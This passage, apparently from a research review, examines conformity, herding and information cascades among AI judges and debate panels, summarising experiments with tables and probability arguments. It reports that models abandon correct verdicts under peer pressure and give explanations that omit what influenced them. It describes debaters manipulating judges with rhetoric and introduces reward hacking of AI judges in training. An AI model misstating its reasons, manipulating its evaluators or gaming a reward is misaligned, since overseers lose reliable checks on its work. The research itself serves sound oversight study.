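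Showing a model a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as showing it a mixed panel, so Hu recommends mixing the panel. But a rational judge should also defer more to a unanimous panel, and a mixed panel would presumably make judges who start out wrong less likely to correct themselves. The result shows that dissent protects right answers, but it doesn't establish that dissent makes judges more accurate overall.

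### Giving in without losing the premise

A judge that gives in may have changed its assessment of the case or only its stated verdict. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to tell which had happened by looking inside four open models. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. One asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, so the step was "Spain" and the answer was "Madrid". After the model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". As the model began its second answer, they examined its internal state with the Jacobian lens, a technique for estimating which words a model is disposed to produce.

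Ni and Zou measured how often the original intermediate step ranked among the lens's top 100 words or word fragments, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated name. A score of 0 means the step ranked there no more often than the unrelated name. The table gives this score for agents that gave in. Ni and Zou also repeated the experiment with the agent's own first answer hidden.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer visible | Score, first answer hidden |
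|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the step that led to their original answer. In Llama, this was clear only when its first answer was hidden. The models don't seem to work out the step again automatically from the question, though they could have done so here. When a coordinator ordered the agents to give a particular answer, the score fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and almost to zero in the others.

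Representing a premise does not show that an agent believes it, since on average the agents that gave in also represented the intermediate step behind their peers' answer. Ni and Zou then strengthened the models' internal representation of the original step. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of trials with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated name instead. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama, so the evidence that agents still had a usable alternative view is strongest for Qwen. The study covers only simple facts that the models knew, and in three of the models no agent gave in on questions about capital cities.

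The smaller Qwen model gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own first answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't. How much a group's agreement shows may therefore depend on whether the agents can see their own earlier verdicts. Keeping a judge's first verdict in view would have protected right answers in this experiment, where every first answer was right, but it might also make a judge keep a wrong one.

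The likelihood ratio of a judge's public verdict depends only on how often the judge gives that verdict on correct and on wrong answers, so it is the same whether the judge was persuaded or just went along. The difference matters if an observer wants to recover the judge's own view. Ni and Zou tried this in free debates among copies of each model, by counting the answers indicated by the agents' internal states instead of the answers they stated. In the first round after the exchange, the votes counted this way were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the stated votes.

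Asking judges why they changed their verdicts is unlikely to work either. Hu trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from beneficial revisions using the model's written explanations, and it did no better than chance. Hu and Qu found that the explanations rarely mentioned the repeated text that had influenced the model. When Kawada and Kellis changed a model's answer by intervening in its internal state, its stated assessment sometimes changed to match. A developer who wants to know a judge's initial verdict should record it before showing the judge the others.

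## Whether AI cascades occur and correct themselves

A cascade takes more than one judge adopting another's verdict, and a wrong cascade does lasting damage only if no later judge reverses it. Most of the conformity experiments described so far can't test whether cascades form or get reversed, because the researchers wrote the earlier verdicts themselves and asked for only one response. That test requires long sequences in which later agents see the choices earlier agents made.

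### Songs in parallel worlds

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran such sequences with 13 models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people sampled unfamiliar songs and decided which to download, sometimes after seeing how often others had downloaded them. The models included Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

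The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each of the four to others. Every model populated 17 separate "worlds":

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and knew nothing about one another's choices.
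- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same world.
- In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

All counts started at zero. A song could therefore take an early lead only through the choices of the first few agents.

The experiment measures departure from independent judgment, not error, because no song is the correct one to recommend. Following the counts may even be sensible for an agent recommending songs to others, since the counts are evidence of what others like.

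### How much the counts mattered

Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far recommendations departed from independent judgment. It compares each song's share of the recommendations in an influence world with its share in the independent world, and is zero if all the shares match. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

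These multiples may exaggerate the difference between models and people. The models' independent choices were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's, and the divergence rises steeply when a world's favourite is a song that independent agents rarely recommended. The tasks also differed, since people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark.

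The other main measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same type. Under strong influence it averaged 2.4 percentage points across the 13 models, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. To make two such worlds match, about 57% of one world's recommendations would have to move to other songs, compared with about 7% for two independent groups of the same size. Reasoning models were on average only slightly more unpredictable than people, and under strong influence three of the five were slightly less unpredictable than people. The other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

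Parallel worlds separate influence from common causes. If all the agents share a taste or a blind spot, every world should favour the same songs, as the independent groups nearly did. Large differences between worlds with the same model and songs must come from what happened early in each world.

The choices of the first 30 agents confirm this. The table shows the correlations between a song's share in an influence world and two predictors, its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in the same influence world. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The second column of each pair leaves those 30 agents out of the share being predicted.

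| Population | Independent share, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average of reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

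The first 30 agents' choices predicted the later agents' choices better than the independent world did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. Without influence, the independent world should be the better predictor, because it averages the choices of 1,440 agents instead of 30. In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly.

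Models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Newer models have since overtaken all 13 of those tested, so they may follow counts less. But even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score in the test, the choices of its first 30 agents predicted later choices better than its independent judgment did.

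### Do cascades correct themselves?

Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and comparing each with the independent ranking. In Music Lab, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the AI populations, the later half was closer in some worlds and farther in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

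Reasoning models were less influenced by the counts but didn't reliably correct themselves either. This is less worrying for a model such as GPT-5, whose choices stayed close to its independent ranking and so had less room to improve. The worlds also ended after 720 agents, so a correction could have come later.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) had 20 or 40 people guess in turn which of two urns was in use. Each person saw all the earlier guesses and privately drew one ball, which pointed to the right urn with probability 5/9 or 6/9. Under the standard cascade model, the first cascade in each sequence should have lasted to the end, but it did so in only 25 of 322 sequences.

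People who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it 84% of the time, so their dissent was informative. The next cascade was right about 21% of the time after a wrong cascade broke, but wrong less than 6% of the time after a right one broke. Later cascades in a sequence were therefore more likely to be right, but the improvement was slow because most broken cascades soon formed again on the same side.

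Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but are less likely to make those with larger expected losses. In the earlier chain of judges whose signals are right 70% of the time, a third judge who sees two approvals is less sure the answer is correct if its own signal is against it than if its signal agrees. Rejecting the answer then has a smaller expected loss. Suppose the judge rejects 2% of the time when its signal agrees and 15% when it doesn't. A rejection then roughly halves the odds that the answer is correct, and an approval raises them by about 6%. If the next six judges behave the same way, nine approvals multiply the odds by about 8 instead of 5.4. Goeree and colleagues prove that in their model, beliefs converge on the truth as the sequence grows.

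For AI judges, this means randomness alone won't correct a cascade. A judge that rejects 5% of answers regardless of what it finds gives later judges no information about those answers. To correct a cascade, a judge has to dissent more often when its own examination goes against the consensus, and later judges have to give those dissents weight.

Even among people, whether cascades correct themselves depends on signals being weak. In an additional session with signals that were right 75% of the time, the first cascade lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences. A chain of fairly accurate AI judges would start fewer wrong cascades, but might also be less likely to reverse the ones it did start.

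*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents that had agreed too early were 1.62 times as likely to ignore a later correction as agents at comparable points in other discussions. More rounds of debate did not necessarily help them recover. Hard questions could cause both the early agreement and the ignored corrections, so the figure doesn't prove that one led to the other.

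### Decisions with known signal accuracy

Experiments closer to the cascade model had more favourable results. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, EXAONE Deep 32B, play a series of customers deciding whether to buy a car that was either good or bad. Each customer saw the earlier decisions and received a private message about the car. A "planner", either a language model or a calculated optimal policy, chose how precise each message would be. In a separate test, the researchers gave the customer model a starting belief and a new signal, then compared its revised belief with the one Bayes' rule gives.

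The model reacted too little to signals that agreed with its starting belief and too much to signals that contradicted it. It therefore ignored its own signal only when the public belief was stronger than a Bayesian judge would have required. Its stated beliefs seem to have been genuine, since it usually bought when they were above 50% and accepted bets at prices below them.

Overreaction of this kind could make a chain more accurate. Suppose judges' own signals are right 70% of the time, and judges give contrary signals twice their proper weight. After two approvals, a judge whose signal favours rejection is undecided and follows its signal. A cascade therefore starts only when one verdict leads by three, and it is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% when a lead of two is enough. But overreaction also delays correct conclusions. In one simulated sequence with a bad car, a Bayesian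 customer's belief that the car was good fell quickly towards zero, while the language model's belief kept recovering after occasional positive messages.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on medical, legal and investment decisions. In each case, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The researchers told the model in the prompt how accurate the clue was and that each adviser was equally accurate. They then estimated how much weight the models gave each source, on a scale where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule requires. They also looked at cases where the evidence was evenly balanced, such as when a single adviser contradicts the private clue.

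| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Followed own clue when evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models generally followed the stronger evidence. When the evidence favoured one option by a single signal, they chose that option 85% to 94% of the time, and almost always when the margin was larger. They gave human and AI advisers equal weight.

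The paper interprets the high weight on legal advisers as something like social pressure, which dominates when evidence is weak. A simpler possible explanation is an overestimate of the advisers' accuracy by less than three percentage points. A weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. The legal task also differed from the others in subject, so the accuracy of the evidence may not be the cause of the high weight.

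Small misjudgments still matter in a chain. With the legal weights, one adviser outweighs a judge's own clue, so every later judge would follow the first verdict. With the investment weights, two advisers are needed to outweigh the clue, as in the standard cascade model. The experiment therefore doesn't support the view that AI judges need unusually strong public evidence before they follow others.

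How often a chain ends in the right verdict also depends on what judges do when the evidence is balanced. In the urn experiments, people followed their own signal in 85% of such cases. At that rate, under the cascade model, a long chain would end in the right verdict 81% of the time if each signal were right 70% of the time. If AI judges followed their own signal 61% of the time, as in the investment task, the figure would be 77%. The 77% is a rough estimate, because the AI models differed widely and none of them took part in an actual chain.

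### What could reconcile the findings

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took part in both the song experiment and the adviser experiment, and EXAONE Deep 32B is not a frontier model. Differences between the tasks therefore probably explain more of the contrast than differences in the models' capability.

The adviser prompts stated how accurate each source was, while the song prompts showed only counts. A song with 300 recommendations looks much better supported than one with 30, even if most of the agents who recommended either song were following earlier agents. Cascades in the model are fragile because judges know that a long run of approvals may rest on little evidence. A judge that treats every approval as independent would see overwhelming support and ignore contrary evidence. The adviser experiment couldn't reveal this mistake, because its prompts presented each adviser as an independent source.

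Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that a larger number of contacts influences an agent more, even when the proportion stays the same. In their simulated social network, an agent almost never shared a political post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. They used a single small model and told it to maximise engagement, so an AI evaluator asked for the truth might respond differently.

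Herding may also depend on how agents learn their peers' opinions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisited an experiment in which agents were told how many of their peers chose each option. When the agents had to infer their peers' opinions from a round-table discussion instead, herding fell sharply and in some versions disappeared. The study also found that frontier models recognised the original set-up as a test of conformity, which may have affected their answers.

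The song experiment also limited what agents could examine. They chose four songs by title and read only those lyrics, and a song that nobody chose could not gain recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, divergence under strong influence fell by 37% and unpredictability by 16%, so limited attention explains part of the effect. An AI judge ruling on one answer doesn't face this limit, but a reviewer choosing which parts of a long file to check does. Removing the limit may not stop agents from copying one another's mistakes, since agents in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) sometimes adopted a peer's wrong answer even though they had enough evidence for the right one.

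The order in which a judge receives information could explain some of the remaining differences. Arghal and colleagues gave the model a starting belief first and a private signal second, and it overreacted to contrary signals. Kawada and Kellis let models form their own view before showing them someone else's answer, and the models discounted their own view. In both cases, the models gave too much weight to whatever came last. The investment task doesn't fit this pattern, because the models saw the advisers last but gave them less weight than their own clue. A developer could easily test this by moving the earlier verdicts from the end of a prompt to the beginning.

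### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a long chain of current frontier judges on cases with known answers while randomly varying whether they can see earlier verdicts. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) comes closest. Its agents, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, voted on candidate answers to graduate-level science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when the running tally was hidden and 67.8% of the time when it was visible. Some agents justified their votes by pointing to the majority. The increase shows that early votes gained influence, but we can't determine from the winning rate alone whether the group chose more wrong answers.

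*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) connects herding to accuracy. On variants of three benchmarks, groups were much more accurate when agents spread their attention over many others than when they concentrated on the most influential source. But this compares different patterns of influence, so it doesn't show whether groups would have been even more accurate with the verdicts hidden.

A direct test could start with a mix of correct and wrong answers and record each judge's private verdict on every answer. These verdicts would show how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes. New calls to the same models would then judge each answer in several separate chains, in random order. Judges would see no earlier verdicts in some chains, only the tally in others, and in the rest the full sequence of verdicts with a note of what each judge had seen. Some judges should also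 reconsider their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, because models often change their answers even then.

The parallel chains would reveal cascades in the same way as the song worlds. If chains judging the same answer reach opposite verdicts more often when judges can see earlier verdicts, those early verdicts are probably influencing the result. By using answers already known to be right or wrong, the researchers could check whether wrong runs break more often than right ones, and whether the judges who break them had privately disagreed. They could also randomly start each chain with a right or wrong verdict and measure how long its effect lasts.

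Baumann and Starnini's method offers a preliminary test that takes less computation. They measured how a single agent responded to every relevant count and used those measurements to predict how posts spread through whole networks, mostly with good accuracy. In a chain of nine judges, there are only 45 tallies that a judge could see before voting. Researchers could measure a judge's response to each tally for every answer and then simulate the chain, provided judges respond to the tally and not to the order of the verdicts.

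The full experiment would need roughly 500 answers in each condition to reliably detect the difference the cascade model predicts. When each judge's signal is right 70% of the time, nine judges reach the wrong verdict 16% of the time in a chain and 10% of the time in private. The difference could be far smaller if the judges share most of their errors. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, private voting is right 75% of the time and a long chain 74.4%. A test that compared only accuracy would almost certainly find no difference there, even though the later judges were ignoring their own evidence.

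## Whether debate makes a panel's verdict more reliable

Supporters of debate expect arguments to keep judges from copying one another's verdicts, because a judge can reject a bad argument however many others accept it. Whether this works depends on who argues. Judges have no verdicts to copy if they hear two debaters argue and then vote privately, but when they argue with one another, they hear verdicts along with the reasons and can copy them.

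Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on people and language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with ten questions on each. Every question paired a true statement with a false one. For example, either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or it funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after reading it.

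### People who vote after a debate

The human part of the study had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one group, 92 people each judged a debate alone. Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer (35% of those who started wrong) and four gave up a right one (11% of those who started right), which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If those rates also held for better-informed judges, debate would raise accuracy only for those who started below about 77%, and would lower it for those who started above that.

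Another 80 people questioned a single model that defended one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

To study voting, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate, afterwards, into 72 groups of three. Group members never saw one another's votes. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the factor by which the final verdict should multiply the odds that the chosen statement is true.

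| Who gives the verdict | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who heard one side | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 0.95 |
| One person who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 1.4 |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | 1.7 |
| Majority of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | 1.9 |
| One person in a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 1.6 |

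The accuracy of the group majorities rose by 19.4 percentage points, while their members' accuracy rose by only 13 on average. Condorcet's theorem explains the difference. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The debate moved the average person from just below one half to well above it. Near p = ½, the majority's probability rises by about 1.5 points for every point that p rises, so a 13-point gain becomes about 19. This fits the case for counting private verdicts, though 72 groups are too few to show that the members' errors were independent.

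After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Discussion did not improve accuracy: seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six switched from wrong to right. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so a group can become more confident after talking without becoming more accurate.

The gains for people who judged alone and for both kinds of voting were statistically significant. But the voting groups reused answers from the other experiments, so they are not separate evidence that debate works. The discussion groups' 11-point gain from reading the debate was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The gain for people who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one (50.6% to 58.4%) was not significant either.

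Even the best of these verdicts is weaker evidence than a private verdict from a single judge who is right 70% of the time, which has a factor of 2.3. An observer who knows how confident people are gets somewhat stronger evidence. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, a factor of about 2.8.

### Model panels with implanted beliefs

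Language models already answered most of the questions correctly before any debate. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, chose the true statement about 85% of the time. To create panels that disagreed, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into each judge's instructions. About half of the judges received a true belief, and the rest received a false one. Panels had three or seven members, and the majority always led by one.

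The identical panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels used five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge had a different demographic persona. In the panels that held a discussion, the judges read the debate and answered privately, then exchanged messages for two rounds and gave a final answer in the third.

| Panel and procedure | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
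|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven identical judges, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Three identical judges, forced to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three identical judges, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven identical judges, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
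| Seven diverse judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only two changes in this table were statistically significant: the fall from 49.0% to 44.0% when identical judges had to agree, and the rise from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven diverse judges discussed the case. No change after the debate itself was significant, nor was any difference in final accuracy between panels of three and seven. With seven judges, discussion helped diverse panels significantly more than identical ones. With three, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

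Forced agreement may do less harm than it appears to. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened 4.1% of the time. The figure from before discussion includes no such penalty, because a majority vote among three judges always produces a decision. The scoring rule could explain anything from none to most of the five-point fall, depending on how many of the deadlocked panels had started with a correct majority.

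The gain in diverse panels is also hard to interpret, because the free-discussion figures measure the accuracy of individual judges rather than of the panel's majority. In the earlier example of nine judges with one signal each, seeing the first vote raised every judge's accuracy from 70% to 90% without making the majority more accurate. Something similar could have happened here. Without any discussion, the majority of seven independent judges who were each right 58.3% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. The diverse judges were surely not independent, but the study did not test a vote among them, so it can't show that discussion was better than a simple majority vote.

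### Who gives way in a discussion

Judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than judges in the majority. When three identical judges discussed a case freely, 25.1% of minority judges did so, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the judges had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences were significant, so arguments did not stop these judges from following the majority.

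When outvoted judges join the majority, their agreement could still be evidence that the majority is right. By Goldman's rule, one judge's switch multiplies the odds that the majority is right by roughly the rate at which outvoted judges join a correct majority, divided by the rate at which they join an incorrect one.

| Panel | Joined a wrong majority | Joined a right majority | What a convert adds |
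|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 25.8% | 17.7% | 0.7 |
| Seven identical judges | 16.5% | 8.6% | 0.5 |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% | 1.4 |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% | 2.5 |

In the identical panels, a judge's switch to the majority was, if anything, evidence that the majority was wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive in these panels, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The data don't establish this. For three identical judges, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant, even after allowing for how confident both sides were. The contrast between identical and diverse panels was significant for seven judges but not for three.

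In panels of seven diverse judges, the arguments seem to have had some influence on the verdicts. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.9% after discussion where false beliefs were in the majority, although it would have fallen if the judges had merely followed the majority. Where true beliefs were in the majority, it rose from 63.2% to 71.7%.

### What the implanted beliefs limit

People in the study already held their mistaken beliefs when it began, whereas the models were instructed to adopt theirs and usually answered correctly without that instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 was usually right 85% of the time, but only 13% before the debate when its instructions included a false belief. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may have been following the first half of this instruction, and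 one that changed its answer may simply have been dropping a role, so neither is much like a judge that has honestly misread a file.

The overall percentages also depend on the mix of beliefs. Identical panels are near 50% accurate because the researchers gave false beliefs the majority in about half of them. Forced agreement cut accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where true beliefs were in the majority and left it almost unchanged, at about 8%, in the others. Real panels may start with a true majority far more often, which would make forced agreement look worse. If 90% of panels had a true majority, forced agreement would lower accuracy from 84% to about 75%, though this estimate also depends on how deadlocked panels are scored.

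The effect of diversity is also hard to interpret, because diverse panels were already more accurate before the debate, and the false beliefs took hold least firmly in them. The result makes mixed panels look promising, but it doesn't show whether their judges corrected one another because the models differed, because the personas differed, or because more of them had never really adopted the false belief.

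Tests on single judges with no implanted belief isolate the effect of debate better, and their results were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, which raises the odds that its verdict is correct from 5.6:1 to 9.4:1. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a significant change, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks, and these models probably knew the relevant facts from training.

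The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge in the study, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, mainly because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second, so its verdict depended more on the order of the speeches than on which side was true. A developer could detect this bias by running each debate in both orders.

### Debates among small judges

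In the Carro experiment, the judges discussed a debate that others had already held. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had judges debate the case themselves. It tested how well open models with up to 14 billion parameters could judge whether a student model's answer to a mathematics, science or general reasoning question was correct. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. They stopped once they agreed, and if they never did, the majority decided.

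All seven combinations that ran with the standard token limit did worse than their strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debating, compared with 87.8% for one copy. A mixed team of Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%, more than three points below Qwen3-4B alone. Each score came from nearly 65,000 judgments, so even the smaller difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, debating with copies that were wrong led a judge to abandon a correct verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. The overall loss was small because the debate ended immediately whenever all three agreed.

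A vote among the same judges might also have scored below the best member, because the mixed teams included weaker models and the identical teams ran their copies at different levels of randomness. So this doesn't show that debate was worse than a vote. In a separate test with stronger judges, the best three-member vote cost three times as much as the best single judge and scored almost the same, 89.61% compared with 89.55%.

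The task also gave the judges little to argue about, because each had the reference answer and mostly had to decide whether the student's answer matched it. They therefore had no evidence to share and little difficult computation to pass on. As Laddha and colleagues note, debate might work better in other formats or on open-ended tasks. For this kind of checking, though, agreement reached through debate deserves no more weight than one good judge's private verdict.

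### A critic whose claims the judge can check

Debate is more likely to help when the judge can check the claims it is given. For example, a critic might point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

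The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows how much the critic improved that score and how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
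|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The three large gains were significant, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as summarising the criticism, as if it were testimony, instead of verifying it.

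It is unclear which condition matters more, since both held in three pairs and both failed in two. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. A useful follow-up would pair a good critic with a judge that doesn't check. Such a judge could still improve by copying the critic, but by the data processing argument, its agreement would add no information to the critic's verdict.

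Something close to that may have happened even in the successful pairs. With a critic present, those judges' scores came within three points of the critic's. Similar scores don't prove that judge and critic made the same mistakes, but an observer who sees them agree should hesitate to count their agreement as two independent verdicts. There is more reason for caution with the gpt-oss pair. The judge's accuracy barely changed even though it did far less checking, which suggests that it replaced its own examination with one of about the same quality. Its final verdict is about as reliable as before, but its agreement with the critic is probably much weaker evidence than agreement from a judge that examined the answer alone.

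Where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 2.25. If a critic cuts the 40% to 30%, the factor rises to 3. Adding a second speaker to defend the answer did not bring the same benefit on the programming problems, because it added advocacy but no independent check.

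Most of the gain came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. A developer who wants a verdict on a checkable answer could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals. The finding concerns judges with no extra training and answers whose flaws they can test, so it may not apply to essays or research plans.

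### Rhetoric and the human judge

A judge that can't check a claim has to rely on how well the debaters argue, and a debater can exploit this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the extent of this problem by having 369 people each judge one written debate about a detective story. The judges had not read the story and knew only what the debaters told them. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the same evidence and could interpret it but not invent facts.

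In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: repeating an early impression, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or speaking at greater length. The researchers assigned the style to the truthful side in some debates and to the false side in others, to separate the effect of rhetoric from that of being right. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect of each style was in the same direction, but none was significant alone.

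Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six model judges, and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6-point figure therefore overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or wordiness. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever moves judges, so the selected debates may be similar to those that training would produce.

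The effect on a verdict depends on which side uses the tricks. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time after a plain debate, so the verdict has a factor of 1.5. If only the false side manipulates, accuracy falls to about 51% and the verdict is almost no evidence. If only the truthful side does, accuracy rises to about 69% and the factor to 2.2. If both sides are equally likely to be the one that manipulates, the effects cancel out on average. The experiment shows that human judges are vulnerable to these tricks, which matters most if the liar has more to gain from rhetoric than the honest debater. Adding judges would not solve the problem if the same trick misleads them all.

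### Debate as a training signal

AI developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, which puts much more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model practises a task and an AI judge rewards the answers it approves. Over many rounds, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving at the task, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

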